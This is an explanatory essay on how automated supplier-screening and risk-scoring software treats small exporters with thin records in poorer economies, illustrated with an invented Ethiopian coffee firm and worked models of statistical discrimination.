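# Automated supplier screening and the exclusion of small firms from poorer economies

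## What supplier screening is and where a small exporter meets it

Supplier screening is the set of checks a company or bank runs on a business before buying from, paying or financing it, and usually repeats for as long as the relationship lasts. A buyer wants to know whether the supplier exists, whether it can deliver, and whether dealing with it could lead to a seized shipment, a fine or a scandal over forced labour. Companies long relied on credit reports, questionnaires and factory visits, and many still do. But a large buyer can have tens of thousands of suppliers, and several governments now require checks on human rights and the environment along supply chains, so buyers use software for much of the initial screening. Some of this software uses AI, mainly to read news, websites and company documents and to match records to firms.

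Screening depends on records, and small firms in poorer economies tend to have few. (Here, small firms have fewer than 250 employees, and poorer economies are countries the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income.) A sound business may lose an order because nobody could find enough information about it.

### From first enquiry to payment

Dembi Ridge Coffee, an invented exporter, has 18 employees in south-western Ethiopia. It buys coffee from about 300 smallholders, then dries, sorts and bags it. A large German roaster, also invented, meets the owner at a trade fair and asks the price of one container, worth about $120,000.

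Before anyone at the roaster discusses the price, a purchasing clerk types the firm's name and tax number into a supplier platform that the roaster rents from a software company. The platform returns a risk score, a number or grade that summarises how likely a supplier is to cause harm, loss or legal trouble. *Sustainability Software for HRDD* (2026), a review of such platforms by the human rights organisation NomoGaia, describes software that grades suppliers as high, medium or low risk from little more than these details, often without contacting them. If the roaster rejects the firm at this stage, it stops answering emails, and Dembi Ridge never learns that a score exists. Other products are more open. S&P Global's *Supply Chain Risk in 2026* describes an assessment that invites the supplier to fill in a questionnaire and lets it see its own result. Whether the firm finds out therefore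 depends partly on which product the buyer chose.

If the score does not settle the matter, the roaster moves on to due diligence, which means checking a business partner for legal, human rights, environmental or financial risk and acting on the findings. Its compliance staff send a form about wages, recruitment fees, age checks, accidents and written policies, and Dembi Ridge's bookkeeper, the only employee comfortable in written English, fills it in at night. Another customer wants much the same facts in a different format. *Reporting requirements in social and environmental due diligence legislation*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes this duplication partly to the laws themselves, because two-thirds of those that regulate products or market access do not specify how companies should exchange supply chain data. A refusal at this stage may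 come as a polite letter, or the file may stay "incomplete" until the season is over. The firm at least knows that a check took place, though perhaps not which answer counted against it.

The next check is proof of origin, which the EU Deforestation Regulation requires for coffee. The importer's statement has to include the location of the land and the date of production, so the roaster's import department asks Dembi Ridge for the coordinates of 300 farms. It may then pass them to a specialist. *The Potential of Big Data Technologies* (Duval, Rouas and Ebdon, 2023) profiles one company that compares satellite radar signals over time, checks them against an image archive going back to 1984, and gives its clients a probability that someone has cleared the forest. The exporter usually hears about a problem at this stage, since nobody else can supply the missing coordinates. The roaster might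 refuse only part of the order and take coffee from the 120 farms already mapped, or it might buy from a large estate with one boundary to draw.

Sanctions matching can happen at any point. The roaster, the banks on both sides and the shipping company each separately compare names with government lists of people and firms they may not deal with. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, also advises American exporters to look foreign buyers up online and then check the government's Consolidated Screening List. Screening software commonly uses fuzzy matching, which treats similarly spelled names as possible matches. The owner of Dembi Ridge is Mehamed Yesuf on his trading licence and Mohammed Yusuf on his passport, and a man on a sanctions list has nearly the same name. The order or the payment stops until an employee compares birth dates. The exporter sees only an unexplained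 delay, and a bank that has reported a suspicion to the authorities may have a legal duty not to tell its client.

Dembi Ridge also asks its bank for trade finance, because the roaster pays 90 days after shipment while the farmers want cash at harvest. Trade finance is the bank credit, guarantees and payment undertakings that cover the time between shipping goods and receiving payment. The bank carries out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which it must make on its clients' identity, ownership and risk, and then looks at accounts and collateral. The ICC Academy, the training arm of the International Chamber of Commerce, lists heavy identity and ownership checks and yes-or-no credit decisions that depend on collateral among the things that slow small firms' entry to supply chain finance. The bank normally tells the firm its decision, but the firm may not hear that a foreign bank has stopped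 working with Ethiopian banks altogether.

If everything goes well, the roaster pays on day 90, and the banks run the names through the lists once more.

### Why the records are thin

A firm has a thin record when there is so little usable data about it that its score rests mainly on assumptions about its country or sector. Dembi Ridge's record is thin for several ordinary reasons.

The exporter's accounts are prepared for the tax office and have not been audited. Kinyua, Changwony and Campbell (2024), in *Government procurement contracts, external audit certification, and financing*, point out that most small and medium-sized firms do not have to publish financial reports, which makes their risk harder for lenders to assess, and that owners have a reason to keep profits looking low in accounts drawn up for tax purposes. Some small firms in poorer economies do have audits. In World Bank (2025)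 survey data on Benin, 292 of 364 firms reported one, though these are raw counts from a sample of formal firms of all sizes, not a national estimate. However, Kinyua and colleagues, using more than 100,000 survey observations, concluded that audit certification did not influence small and medium-sized firms' access to finance.

Company registers also affect screening. The World Bank's *Digital pathways to entrepreneurship* compares 50 economies and finds that online registration is fairly common even where incomes are low, but that digital storage of company and ownership information drops much more steeply as income falls. A screening platform in Munich can make little use of a registry's paper files. Income is not the only factor, though. Tanzania scored 15 points above the average for digital services and online information, and in Rwanda an entrepreneur can register a company online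 for free in as little as six hours.

Much trade is never documented. According to the OECD's *Breaking the Vicious Circles of Informal Employment and Low‑Paying Work*, informal workers make up nearly 60 percent of the workforce worldwide and 90 percent in low-income countries. Dembi Ridge pays farmers in cash at the gate. Duval and colleagues describe a company that maps supply chains from customs records, which it buys for countries such as India and the United States. The company learns of a shipment within one country only if a partner firm carries the goods or someone has published the information. Its maps therefore often omit the stretch from farm to exporter, where many of the human rights and environmental risks lie.

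Journalists do not write about coffee-drying stations either, unless something goes badly wrong. Another company in the same study collects news, social media posts and NGO pages in more than 50 languages and turns them into alerts about suppliers. Duval and colleagues call places and people that generate little such material "data deserts". A tool that counts bad news will find none about Dembi Ridge and return a clean result, while a tool that searches for a published human rights policy will also find nothing and return a poor result.

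Some of the firm's records exist but are filed under different spellings of its name, which can make its record look thin. Entity resolution, the job of deciding whether records in different sources refer to the same firm or person, is hard when the original name is in Amharic script and each clerk spells it differently in Latin letters. A common company number would help, but no global and widely recognised identifier exists, according to *Due diligence* (Leite, 2024), an article in the World Customs Organization's magazine.

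### Two ways for a check to go wrong

A false positive is an alert or refusal triggered by a sound firm, and a false negative is clearance of an unsafe one.

| | The check ends in an alert or refusal | The check clears the firm |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm is sound** | False positive | Correct clearance |
| **The firm is unsafe** | Correct alert or refusal | False negative |

NomoGaia gives examples of both mistakes. A small local business in Canada with no website, and so no published policies, could receive a "high" risk rating however well it treats its staff. So could a small business owner in East Asia who recruits ethically and pays fairly but has put nothing in writing. Conversely, one platform still listed the polysilicon maker Hoshine as a "good" performer a year after US customs had placed it on a list of sanctioned entities. These examples come from the field experience of human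 rights practitioners, so they show that each mistake is possible but not how often it happens.

A false negative may end with a container in customs detention, which the buyer will notice, but a false positive leaves no trace on the buyer's side because the rejected supplier never ships anything that could prove the decision wrong. Some refusals that hurt a sound firm are not false positives, since the roaster may be quite sure that Dembi Ridge is honest and still decide that one container is not worth the paperwork.

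### Software, law and commercial choice

That last case is why it matters to separate three causes of exclusion: the software, legal requirements, and what buyers and banks would have done anyway.

The software is the cause when a competent person, working under the same law and with the same commercial interests, would have let the firm through. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly imagines a small microchip supplier in Japan, where public information about regulatory action is hard to get. A platform that cannot adapt its procedure to that fact might block the deal automatically. (Japan is a rich country, so thin records are not only a problem of poverty.)

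It is hard to tell how much of a buyer's screening the law requires, and a letter that begins "due to legal requirements" is weak evidence. Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act binds only the enterprises within its scope, but, as the Vietnamese WTO Center's *Supply chain due diligence legislation in Germany* explains, it can affect whether a supplier keeps its place in the chain. Buyers partly decide for themselves how much to ask, and BAFA, the German agency that enforces the act, acknowledges that companies sometimes demand too much of suppliers. Some companies would ask questions even without a statute. OECD's *How are companies implementing due diligence for responsible business conduct?* (2026) found that around 40 percent of the 10,000 largest listed companies publish environmental or social commitments for their supply chains, and suggested that regulation and the companies' own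 exposure to risk may both be reasons.

Commercial choice would exclude some small firms even without automated screening. Leite says a compliance report starts at around $100 and costs more for a complicated case. That is negligible on Dembi Ridge's container but 5 percent of the value of a $2,000 trial order. Small firms also have more trouble borrowing. The World Bank's *What new Enterprise Survey data reveal about Ethiopia's firm-size divide* reports that in 2025 lenders rejected 34.6 percent of small firms (5 to 19 employees) that applied for loans and 1.5 percent of large ones (100 or more). Among small firms that had not applied, 42.8 percent gave collateral as the main reason. These figures concern ordinary loans, not trade finance, and demands for collateral are much older than supplier platforms.

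One cause can also lead to another. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights conduct, has published an opinion that due diligence laws and forced labour bans are driving companies to adopt AI tools. If a company buys a platform because of a law, and the platform then gives a sound exporter a bad grade, both the law and the platform have contributed to that grade. It helps to ask what would have happened to the exporter if only one of them had been different.

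If a buyer has fewer small suppliers after installing a platform, the cause may be the platform or the new law that prompted the purchase, so the drop alone doesn't show that the software excluded them. A better study would compare buyers under the same law that adopted software at different dates. It would test whether, after adoption, suppliers with thin records lost orders more often than suppliers of similar size in the same country and sector that had fuller records.

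A cheaper test would enter the same firm twice, once with a website and a written policy and once without. Since nothing at the warehouse would have changed, any difference in the grade would come from the paperwork. NomoGaia's account suggests that the grades would often differ, because the scan checks only whether a policy exists. A one-paragraph statement from 2012 can still earn a low risk rating. A bad grade excludes a firm only if someone acts on it. To measure how much the score affects purchasing staff's decisions, a buyer could give them all the same supplier files and randomly choose who sees the scores.

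The most direct evidence would come from visiting firms that screening had turned away. NomoGaia describes how two Indian metals suppliers might both be rated "high", while a site visit could find the risks under control at one and exploitation at the other. If visits to a random sample of rejected firms found sound businesses much more often among those with thin records than among the rest, that would be strong evidence that the screen treated firms with thin records more harshly than their conduct deserved. Such a study would need the help of buyers or software companies, because the scoring methods are proprietary and only they know which firms were screened.

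## How an automated supplier score is built

To produce the grade that the roaster's clerk sees for Dembi Ridge, software gathers records, identifies those that concern the firm, sorts the events they describe by kind of risk, weights and adds the results, and compares the total with a limit. Some products score only a firm's country and industry.

Outsiders know these steps mostly from vendors' documents and from researchers' conversations with people who design, sell and use the tools. For *The "Digital Turn" of Value Chain Due Diligence Regulation*, Eller and Duval (2026) collected webinars, technical documentation and promotional material, attended six corporate and industry events, and held 12 conversations with developers, corporate users, regulators and others. They examined whether the tools give workers and communities a real voice, so the study covers small exporters only indirectly,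 and they call their findings indicative. Galit Sarfaty interviewed technology firms, consultants and human rights advocates and did case studies of two providers, Sayari and Assent. In *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she argues that technology firms help interpret the legal duty of due diligence when they decide what counts as a human rights risk and how severe it is. Such research can show how people design a score, but not how often a sound firm gets a bad one.

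### Collecting the records

A scoring company can take records from public sources or ask the supplier for them. Sayari links company registrations, ownership filings and trade records, so a supplier may not know that it has a file there. Assent relies on supplier declarations and product documents, such as statements of what materials a part contains, according to NomoGaia's comparison of platforms. The comparison also finds that Assent assesses compliance with product rules, not social conditions. Sayari's kind of data would include little about Dembi Ridge, perhaps a registry entry and an export declaration for each container. A company using Assent's method would still be waiting for Dembi Ridge's bookkeeper to return a form.

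Other companies monitor the news. Prewave, an Austrian company whose software German firms increasingly use to comply with their supply chain law, regularly collects data from social media, news reports and public databases to look for early signs of trouble at particular suppliers. RepRisk, a Swiss data provider, also uses media and other outside reports but deliberately excludes what companies publish about themselves. A new page about fair wages on Dembi Ridge's website would therefore not improve its rating at RepRisk, although it might help with a platform that searches for written policies.

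Some companies also create records where none exist, by surveying workers. &Wider, a Dutch company, phones workers and asks 20 simple questions, which they answer in about five minutes by pressing 1, 2 or 3. Workers don't need to be able to read, and the method works even if nobody has written about their employer. Ulula, a Canadian company now owned by the ratings firm EcoVadis, runs similar surveys by text message and chat. Eller and Duval point out that the provider still chooses the questions and the respondents and turns the answers into grades or colour codes. But the answers at least concern the firm itself. Anonymity would be harder to promise at Dembi Ridge, which has only 18 employees.

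The records that small exporters lack are often the ones buyers check most. In March and April 2025, the trade publication Compliance Week and the software company GAN Integrity surveyed 181 professionals, most of them in compliance and risk, according to Compliance Week's *CW survey finds compliance teams struggling to scale due diligence*. In the results, published in GAN Integrity's *The State of Third-Party Due Diligence*, the most common check, at 72 percent, was of company registration and financial stability. Only 35 percent identified the people who ultimately own a business partner, and between 30 and 37 percent systematically evaluated forced labour, environmental violations and similar matters. Dembi Ridge treats its staff well, but its accounts have no auditor's signature, so it would do worst on the check that buyers make most often.

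Buyers and scoring companies often take company facts from commercial databases. One of the largest, Orbis, combines accounts and ownership data from many countries. OECD economists compared it with official business statistics in 2020 and found that the firms in it were larger, older and more productive than firms in general, even within the same size class. They worked mainly with richer countries, where most companies have to file some information. Coverage of an 18-person exporter in Ethiopia is probably much worse, though the comparison can't show by how much.

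Buyers have doubts about their data too. KPMG's *Global TPRM survey* (2026), on managing risk from suppliers and other third parties, covered 851 senior leaders in 16 countries. KPMG reports that just one in five organisations claimed the highest level of data quality, and that those organisations were much more confident in their decisions.

### Matching records to the firm

Next, the software works out which records concern the supplier, a step called entity resolution. This is easy when the clerk has entered a tax number or a DUNS number (the identifier that the data company Dun & Bradstreet assigns to businesses) and the record has the same number. News reports rarely include such numbers, so the software has to compare names, towns, products and directors and estimate how likely it is that a story is about this exporter and not another business named after the same ridge.

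A mistake at this step does more harm to a firm with a thin record. If the software wrongly attaches a story about unpaid wages to a company that already has 200 correct articles, a reviewer will probably notice that the story doesn't fit, and even if nobody does, it is one item in 201. If the software attached the same story to Dembi Ridge, it would be the only item in the firm's news file. A missed match also does more harm to a small firm, because the missing document could be its only certificate or customs record.

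Links between firms can also mislead. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes providers such as Altana AI that claim to map a company's entire supply chain from customs data, company registers and bills of lading, the documents a carrier issues for goods it has taken on board. But techUK (2026), the British technology trade association, warns that these maps currently show connections between companies and not necessarily the path a product takes, and recommends using them to narrow a search. If Dembi Ridge once sold ten sacks of coffee to a trader who also buys from an estate with a child labour problem, the map may link all three, even though none of the estate's coffee ever passed through Dembi Ridge's warehouse.

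### Classifying the events

Once the software has collected text that appears to be about the firm, language models (AI that reads and writes text) can record whether each item reports an incident and, if so, what kind, how serious and how recent it is. Eller and Duval describe how Prewave uses machine learning and language processing to detect each supplier's risks and sort them into categories. Some newer products carry out several steps in a row without human input. Diligent, which sells compliance software, advertises time savings of up to 80 percent for supplier review teams that use such a tool.

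Classification can vary from one run to the next because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. It might label a report about late wages "labour dispute" one day and "forced labour" the next. Such differences mostly cancel out for a company with hundreds of reports, but not for a company with only one. Panellists at a compliance conference in November 2026 warned that AI's randomness and bias can undermine due diligence, according to Compliance Week's *The two sides of the coin in AI risk management* (2026). A software company can reduce the problem by running the classification several times and flagging reports that receive different labels. Better models will also help, but they can't make up for missing reports.

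The choice of categories matters at least as much. Eller and Duval argue that tools of this type favour harms that leave a digital footprint and fit a standard label, and that they locate problems at the supplier and leave out the buyer's purchasing practices. For example, if the bank refuses Dembi Ridge credit and the farmers complain online that their money is late, the alert will name Dembi Ridge. The roaster's 90-day payment terms are part of the cause, but no one has posted about them.

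*AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that more than half of the organisations in a Compliance Week survey use AI in third-party due diligence. In an earlier survey of 181 professionals, from spring 2025, the most common use was real-time risk monitoring, at 21.9 percent, followed by automated document review, at 15.8 percent. Adoption has very likely grown in the roughly 18 months between the surveys, but they don't show by how much, because the earlier figures are for single tasks and the later one covers any use of AI. GAN Integrity also notes that early adopters wanted fewer false positives, among other things, so AI may be helping some sound firms get through screening faster.

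Only 38 percent of the organisations in the newer survey track how their third parties use or govern AI. A company that sells supplier scores is a third party to the buyer, so many buyers probably know little about how AI helped to produce the scores they use.

### Weighting and adding up

S&P Global explains its scoring method unusually clearly. Its Risk Exposure Assessment turns raw data into indicators, combines the indicators into 14 risk factors, groups the factors into environmental, social and governance dimensions, and adds these up to a score from 0 to 100. It then converts the score into one of seven grades, from "Very Low" to "Very High". A "controversy multiplier" can change a risk factor when there are signs of a scandal.

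The assessment needs only two facts about a supplier, the location of its headquarters and its industry code. The code comes from the Global Industry Classification Standard, which investors use to sort listed companies. A score based only on these facts contains no information about the firm's conduct, and any two firms with the same location and code get the same score. Dembi Ridge would probably share its code with plantation owners and international grain traders. S&P Global presents this minimal data requirement as an advantage for buyers, who don't have to send questionnaires or wait for suppliers to respond. It describes the result as a measure of exposure to risk, not of how well the firm manages that risk. That distinction is fair, but easy to overlook when the grade appears beside the supplier's name.

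Country figures enter such scores through public indices. S&P draws on the World Bank, the V-Dem research project on democracy and civil liberties, and the International Trade Union Confederation's index of workers' rights. NomoGaia lists other indices that platforms commonly use, covering slavery, conflict, corruption and human development. The UN's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. A platform that uses it to measure social rights therefore gives every supplier in a poor country a higher risk rating partly because the country is poor. There is some basis for this, since poverty is associated with some abuses, including child labour. But it means that a careful employer in Ethiopia starts with a higher risk rating than a careless one in Luxembourg.

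More detailed data help up to a point. Maplecroft's *Industry Risk Data*, which the risk consultancy sells for screening thousands of suppliers, covers 51 issues in 80 industries and 198 countries. Every business in the world therefore falls into one of at most 15,840 pairs of country and industry. The figures can differ between Ethiopian farming and Ethiopian banking, but not between Dembi Ridge and a neighbouring exporter in the same industry.

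Headquarters data go wrong more often for big firms, and often in their favour. NomoGaia describes trading companies that mine and refine in the Philippines or the Democratic Republic of Congo but are rated low risk because a platform lists them under a corporate office in Switzerland. In March 2026 S&P Global wrote that, for climate hazards to large listed companies, methods that use the headquarters country to represent the whole company give significantly different results from its own data on actual sites. Dembi Ridge has one site, so its headquarters location is at least correct, but the software scores its warehouse using a national average. NomoGaia makes the same complaint about India, where a single conflict rating covers both Kashmir and the quiet hill town of Shimla.

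Suppliers can also add to their own Prewave scores by uploading certificates, reports, policies and declarations to a scorecard. According to Prewave's documentation, a site with an accredited certificate of its own, such as an ISO standard, "gets 100 for that category". Eller and Duval found what appeared to be limited scrutiny of the quality of the uploaded documents. A small firm's bookkeeper can photograph a wage policy and improve the score in an afternoon, which a purely modelled score would not allow. But an accredited certificate requires an auditor's visit, and the fee is a far larger share of sales for a firm that ships one container of coffee than for one that ships a hundred. Eller and Duval describe the scoring criteria and their weights as unknown.

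Independent analysis of such platforms is limited, partly because they are fairly new, as NomoGaia notes. The published rules are therefore the best available guide to how a sparse record affects a supplier's score.

### What happens when data are missing

A weighted sum needs a value for every item, and most of the values for Dembi Ridge do not exist. A software company has to decide how to handle the gaps. It can produce a filled-in score, which replaces the missing values with an average for the country or sector. It can count the absence of bad news as a sign that the firm is safe. Or it can decline to score the firm and mark it as unrated.

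A hypothetical platform shows how much depends on this choice. It scores risk from 0 (safe) to 100. Country and industry carry 40 percent of the weight, written policies and certificates 30 percent, bad news 20 percent, and accounts and ownership records 10 percent. A total above 60 triggers an alert. Every Ethiopian coffee exporter gets 70 for country and industry, which adds 28 points to its total.

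A neighbouring exporter treats its workers the same way Dembi Ridge does, but it has a website, audited accounts and one old newspaper story about a wage dispute. It gets 20 for policies, 30 for news and 20 for accounts, and its total is 28 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 42. For Dembi Ridge, the platform has the first 28 points but no data on policies, news or accounts. Suppose the averages for the country and sector are 70 for policies, 40 for news and 60 for accounts.

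| What the platform does with the blanks | Dembi Ridge's total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the averages | 28 + 21 + 8 + 6 = 63 | Alert |
| Treats silence as safety | 28 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 28 | Clearance, with a better score than the neighbour |
| Marks the firm as unrated | None | Whatever the buyer does with unrated firms |

The two firms behave identically, and nothing about Dembi Ridge changes from one row to the next. The platform could also fill the gaps less visibly, by dropping the three missing items and dividing by the remaining weight, 28 ÷ 0.4, which gives 70. This assumes that the firm's policies, news and accounts are all exactly as risky as its country, though it looks neutral because nobody has inserted an invented figure.

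S&P's method fills gaps in a supplier's data with industry and country averages. Its separate *Supplier Physical Risk Assessment Methodology*, which covers hazards such as floods and heat, uses other location data when a supplier's exact sites are unknown or the information is too burdensome to collect. Estimating missing data is a sensible way to rank thousands of suppliers quickly. Among firms with thin records, it helps those that are worse than their country's average but harms sound firms in countries with bad averages, because they lack the data to show that they are better.

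Scores that count incidents treat a lack of reports as a sign of low risk. RepRisk's index runs from 0 to 100 and rises with reported incidents, so a firm that nobody has written about gets the lowest and best score. This favours Dembi Ridge, but it equally favours an exporter who employs 12-year-olds in a valley that no journalist visits. The same blind spot matters when researchers use RepRisk data to measure the effects of due diligence laws. RepRisk's separate letter rating removes part of the advantage by combining the firm's own incidents with the average risk of its countries and sectors. S&P's assessment also seems to mix the two treatments, since it fills gaps with averages but its controversy multiplier has no effect when there is no news.

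Policy scans are harsher than any row in the table because they count a missing document against the firm. On the made-up platform, a score of 100 for missing policies would add 30 points, more than Ethiopia and the coffee trade add together. S&P's supplier questionnaire, a separate product from the modelled score, accepts private documents for most questions but requires public evidence for questions about policy. A child labour policy printed and hung on the warehouse wall would not count until someone put it online. This may be the cheapest gap to fix in Dembi Ridge's file, provided someone tells the owner about it.

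Marking a firm as unrated most accurately describes what the rating company knows. The buyer may then telephone the firm, or may have set up its purchasing system to block orders to ungraded firms. If the order is blocked, Dembi Ridge loses the sale even though the rating company has made no mistake. S&P makes its modelled score "subject to data availability", so some suppliers may get no score, but this should be rare because the score needs only two facts.

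### From score to decision

The last step compares the score with a limit. S&P presents a funnel to show how a buyer might use its products. The modelled score covers about 2,000 suppliers, and the buyer invites the 500 or so with substantial exposure to fill in a questionnaire. About 100 of these have persistent weaknesses, and perhaps 30 end up with corrective measures or an on-site audit. In this design, a high score prompts the buyer to send Dembi Ridge a questionnaire, which gives the firm a chance to replace the averages with facts. A score filled in with averages does little damage if the buyer follows the funnel to the end.

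NomoGaia reports that some companies stop after the initial screen and write their modern slavery statements from it without engaging suppliers in any meaningful way. Staffing is probably one reason. In the 2025 survey, 52 percent of organisations ran their compliance programmes with ten or fewer full-time employees, while more than half dealt with over 500 third parties. On average, organisations did a deeper check on about 35 percent of their third parties. At that rate, a team responsible for 1,000 would have 350 to investigate. Dropping Dembi Ridge would spare the team one of these investigations, whether or not it used software.

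The limit does not have to involve a score of the firm. In that survey, high-risk countries or industries were among the top triggers for a deeper check, along with score thresholds, bad press and opaque ownership. If its country is a trigger, Dembi Ridge gets the deeper check however well it does on everything else. The buyer chose that rule, perhaps with a law in mind, and the software only applies it quickly and without exceptions.

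Deeper checks take time even when the supplier passes. GAN Integrity found that 48 percent of them close within one to two weeks, while 24 percent take more than four weeks and 9 percent more than 12. The survey covered third parties of every kind, and a firm with few documents and one English-speaking bookkeeper would plausibly be among the slow cases. Dembi Ridge has to pay its farmers at harvest, so if the roaster takes 12 weeks to clear it, Dembi Ridge may already have sold the coffee to a local trader at a lower price.

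## Why few records can lead to refusal

Dembi Ridge could lose the order even if the platform handled the gaps in its file as well as statistics allows. A careful statistician with only one document about a firm would also use what she knew about similar firms, so her estimate would be close to their average. If that average is below the buyer's limit, a sound firm fails because it has too few records to raise its score enough.

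### How much a firm's own records count

Imagine that every exporter has a true quality, one number for how safe it is to buy from. Higher is better here, the reverse of the risk scores above. Nobody can observe this number. A buyer sees only records, such as an audit or a delivery history, and each record equals the true quality plus a random error, because an auditor may come on a bad day or a bookkeeper may misread a question. The buyer also knows the average for firms of the same kind. The best estimate combines the two:

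score = w × (average of the firm's own records) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here n is the number of records, τ (tau) is the spread of true quality within the group, and σ (sigma) is the typical error in one record, both measured as standard deviations. The weight w comes from a general rule that each piece of information should count in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The average of n independent records has a precision of n/σ², and the group average, used as a guess about one member, has a precision of 1/τ². The weight w is the records' share of the total precision. It rises towards 1 as records accumulate and falls towards 0 as records get noisier or the firms in the group get more alike. With no records, w is 0 and the score is purely filled-in.

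The version for a single record comes from labour economics. Edmund Phelps's "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism" (1972) describes an employer who judges applicants by an imperfect test and by the average of the group they belong to. Aigner and Cain wrote out his model in "Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets" (1977), and their weight is the one above with n = 1. Economists call the result statistical discrimination. It can arise without prejudice, when a decision-maker fills gaps in what she knows about a person with facts about the person's group.

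Now take a group with an average of 50, τ = 10 and σ = 20, and a buyer who accepts any score of 60 or more. An exporter with a true quality of 75 has one record, so w = 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2 and its expected score is 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 50 = 55. Luck can still help, because the error in the record moves the score by a fifth of its size, which gives the score a standard deviation of 4. But the pass mark is 1.25 standard deviations away, and the chance of reaching it is about 11 percent. The single record would have to come out at 100 or more, 25 points better than the firm really is. (The example doesn't cap records at 100.)

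With 16 records, w is 0.8 and the same firm almost always passes. The error also works the other way, for a weak firm in a group with a good average:

| True quality | Group average | Records | w | Expected score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 55 | 11% |
| 75 | 50 | 16 | 0.8 | 70 | 99% |
| 45 | 70 | 1 | 0.2 | 65 | 89% |
| 45 | 70 | 16 | 0.8 | 50 | Under 1% |

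Having few records leads to refusals of good firms across the whole group, not only of a firm as good as 75, which is rare in a group that averages 50. About 16 percent of the group's firms have a true quality above 60. With one record each, only 1.3 percent of the group would pass, and with 16 records each about 13 percent would. Even if every firm that passed on one record had a true quality above 60, the buyer would have refused more than nine out of ten of the firms above 60.

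### Accurate averages and the firms they misjudge

One objection is that the group average is accurate information. If some kinds of exporter really do cause trouble more often, a buyer who ignores this will make worse decisions. In the example, if the buyer judged each firm in the weaker group only by its single record, a third would pass, but the true quality of those that passed would average about 55, which is below the pass mark.

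An estimate that is right on average overrates some members of a group as much as it underrates others, so two equally able groups receive the same average pay even if the test works badly for one of them. Aigner and Cain therefore conclude that Phelps's model doesn't describe economic discrimination.

I think this is correct about pay and much less reassuring about orders.

The exporter with a true quality of 75 has an expected score of 55. A firm in the same group with a true quality of 25 has an expected score of 45. In a labour market where everyone gets a job at some wage, the two errors cancel out in the group's pay. A buyer with a pass mark refuses both firms, so the weak firm gains nothing from its 20 extra points, while the sound firm loses an order because its score is 20 points too low.

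Aigner and Cain include a model with this feature, taken from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. In its extreme form, two groups have the same abilities, but the test measures ability perfectly for one group and not at all for the other. Employers hire only people whose expected ability is above the common average, so half of the first group qualifies and nobody in the second does, although the employers care only about ability.

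Later theory suggests that such gaps are hard to avoid. The equal-pay result holds when pay rises in a straight line with estimated skill, and *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, explains that average pay can differ when it does not. A pass mark is an extreme departure from a straight line, because the outcome changes only at a single score. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) applies a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, which compares how useful two sources of information are to any decision-maker. It concludes that statistical discrimination is inevitable, because if one group's signals are less informative, some employers will have reason to pay that group less on average.

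Hiding the country from the software would not necessarily help. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that the disparity can persist when the decision-maker cannot see an applicant's group, because a score estimated from the applicant's other data reflects the difference between the groups. More precise information about the group with the lower average can eliminate the disparity.

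The objection also assumes that the buyer has the right average. An index of poverty or labour rights describes a whole country, and the firms that already export coffee to Europe may be better than the index suggests. If their true average were 58 and the scoring company used that instead of 50, the sound firm's expected score would rise from 55 to 61.4, and it would pass nearly two-thirds of the time on the same single record.

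### The buyer's limit and the cost of a closer look

A pass mark of 60 is arbitrary, but a buyer can calculate a limit from what it stands to gain and lose. If an order earns the buyer a margin M when all goes well and costs it a loss L when there is trouble, and the chance of trouble is p, the expected gain is (1 − p) × M − p × L. This is positive only when p is below M / (M + L). If the roaster expects to make $10,000 on Dembi Ridge's container and to lose $990,000 in a forced labour scandal, the limit is 1 percent. On these figures, it would be right to refuse a firm that it believed was 98 percent likely to be fine.

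This formula helps to separate the three causes of exclusion. The law mostly affects L, the possible loss. If the worst outcome were the loss of a $120,000 shipment, the buyer could accept a chance of trouble of up to 7.7 percent. A large fine or an import ban lowers that limit, even for a buyer with no software. The software affects the estimate of p, the chance of trouble. The third cause, the margin, is commercial, and it shrinks with the order while a scandal costs about the same. At the same rate of profit, a $2,000 trial order earns about $167, so with a possible loss of $990,000 the buyer should accept a chance of trouble of no more than about one in 6,000.

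Having few records also raises p directly, even for a firm with a good score. Suppose trouble means a true quality below 40, and two firms from the group in the example both score 60, one on a single record and the other on 16. The standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty is 8.9 points for the first firm and 4.5 for the second. The chance that true quality is below 40 is therefore 1.3 percent for the first firm and less than one in 100,000 for the second. A buyer with a 1 percent limit refuses the first firm and accepts the second.

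Aigner and Cain reach a similar result by assuming an employer who dislikes risk and marks down each estimate according to how uncertain it is. But they doubted that this could explain much of the wage gap between black and white Americans, because large firms can spread their risks, less cautious employers can hire the people others underrate, and a big enough gap should encourage someone to design a better test. The same arguments apply to coffee. A less cautious roaster could buy from Dembi Ridge at a discount, so Dembi Ridge would lose some money but keep its trade. This works only if buyers differ, though, and roasters that are subject to the same law and rent the same platform would tend to refuse the same firms.

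The buyer could also find out more before deciding. Suppose a site visit costs $4,000 and reveals the truth, and the buyer would otherwise refuse. The visit is worth paying for if (1 − p) × M is more than $4,000. With a 5 percent chance of trouble, that figure is $9,500 for the container, so the buyer sends someone. For an order a third of the size, it is about $3,170, and the buyer refuses without a visit. At this rate of profit, the break-even order is about $50,000. Below that, a supplier's conduct doesn't affect the decision because the buyer doesn't check it.

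A buyer that expects to order for ten years can spread the cost of the visit over all the orders, which may be why a supplier it met at a trade fair is at a disadvantage against an established one. Distance also raises the cost, and the supplier can bear part of it. Aigner and Cain noted that living apart from white employers might impose extra search and information costs on black workers, and Dembi Ridge is much farther from its German buyer than those workers were from employers.

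### Refusals that prevent their own correction

If the buyer screens the sound firm in the example again next season with the same single record, the firm gets the same score, not a new 11 percent chance. Meanwhile, its accepted neighbour has made a delivery, passed an inspection and gained a customer who will vouch for it, so the neighbour's own records count for more at the next screening.

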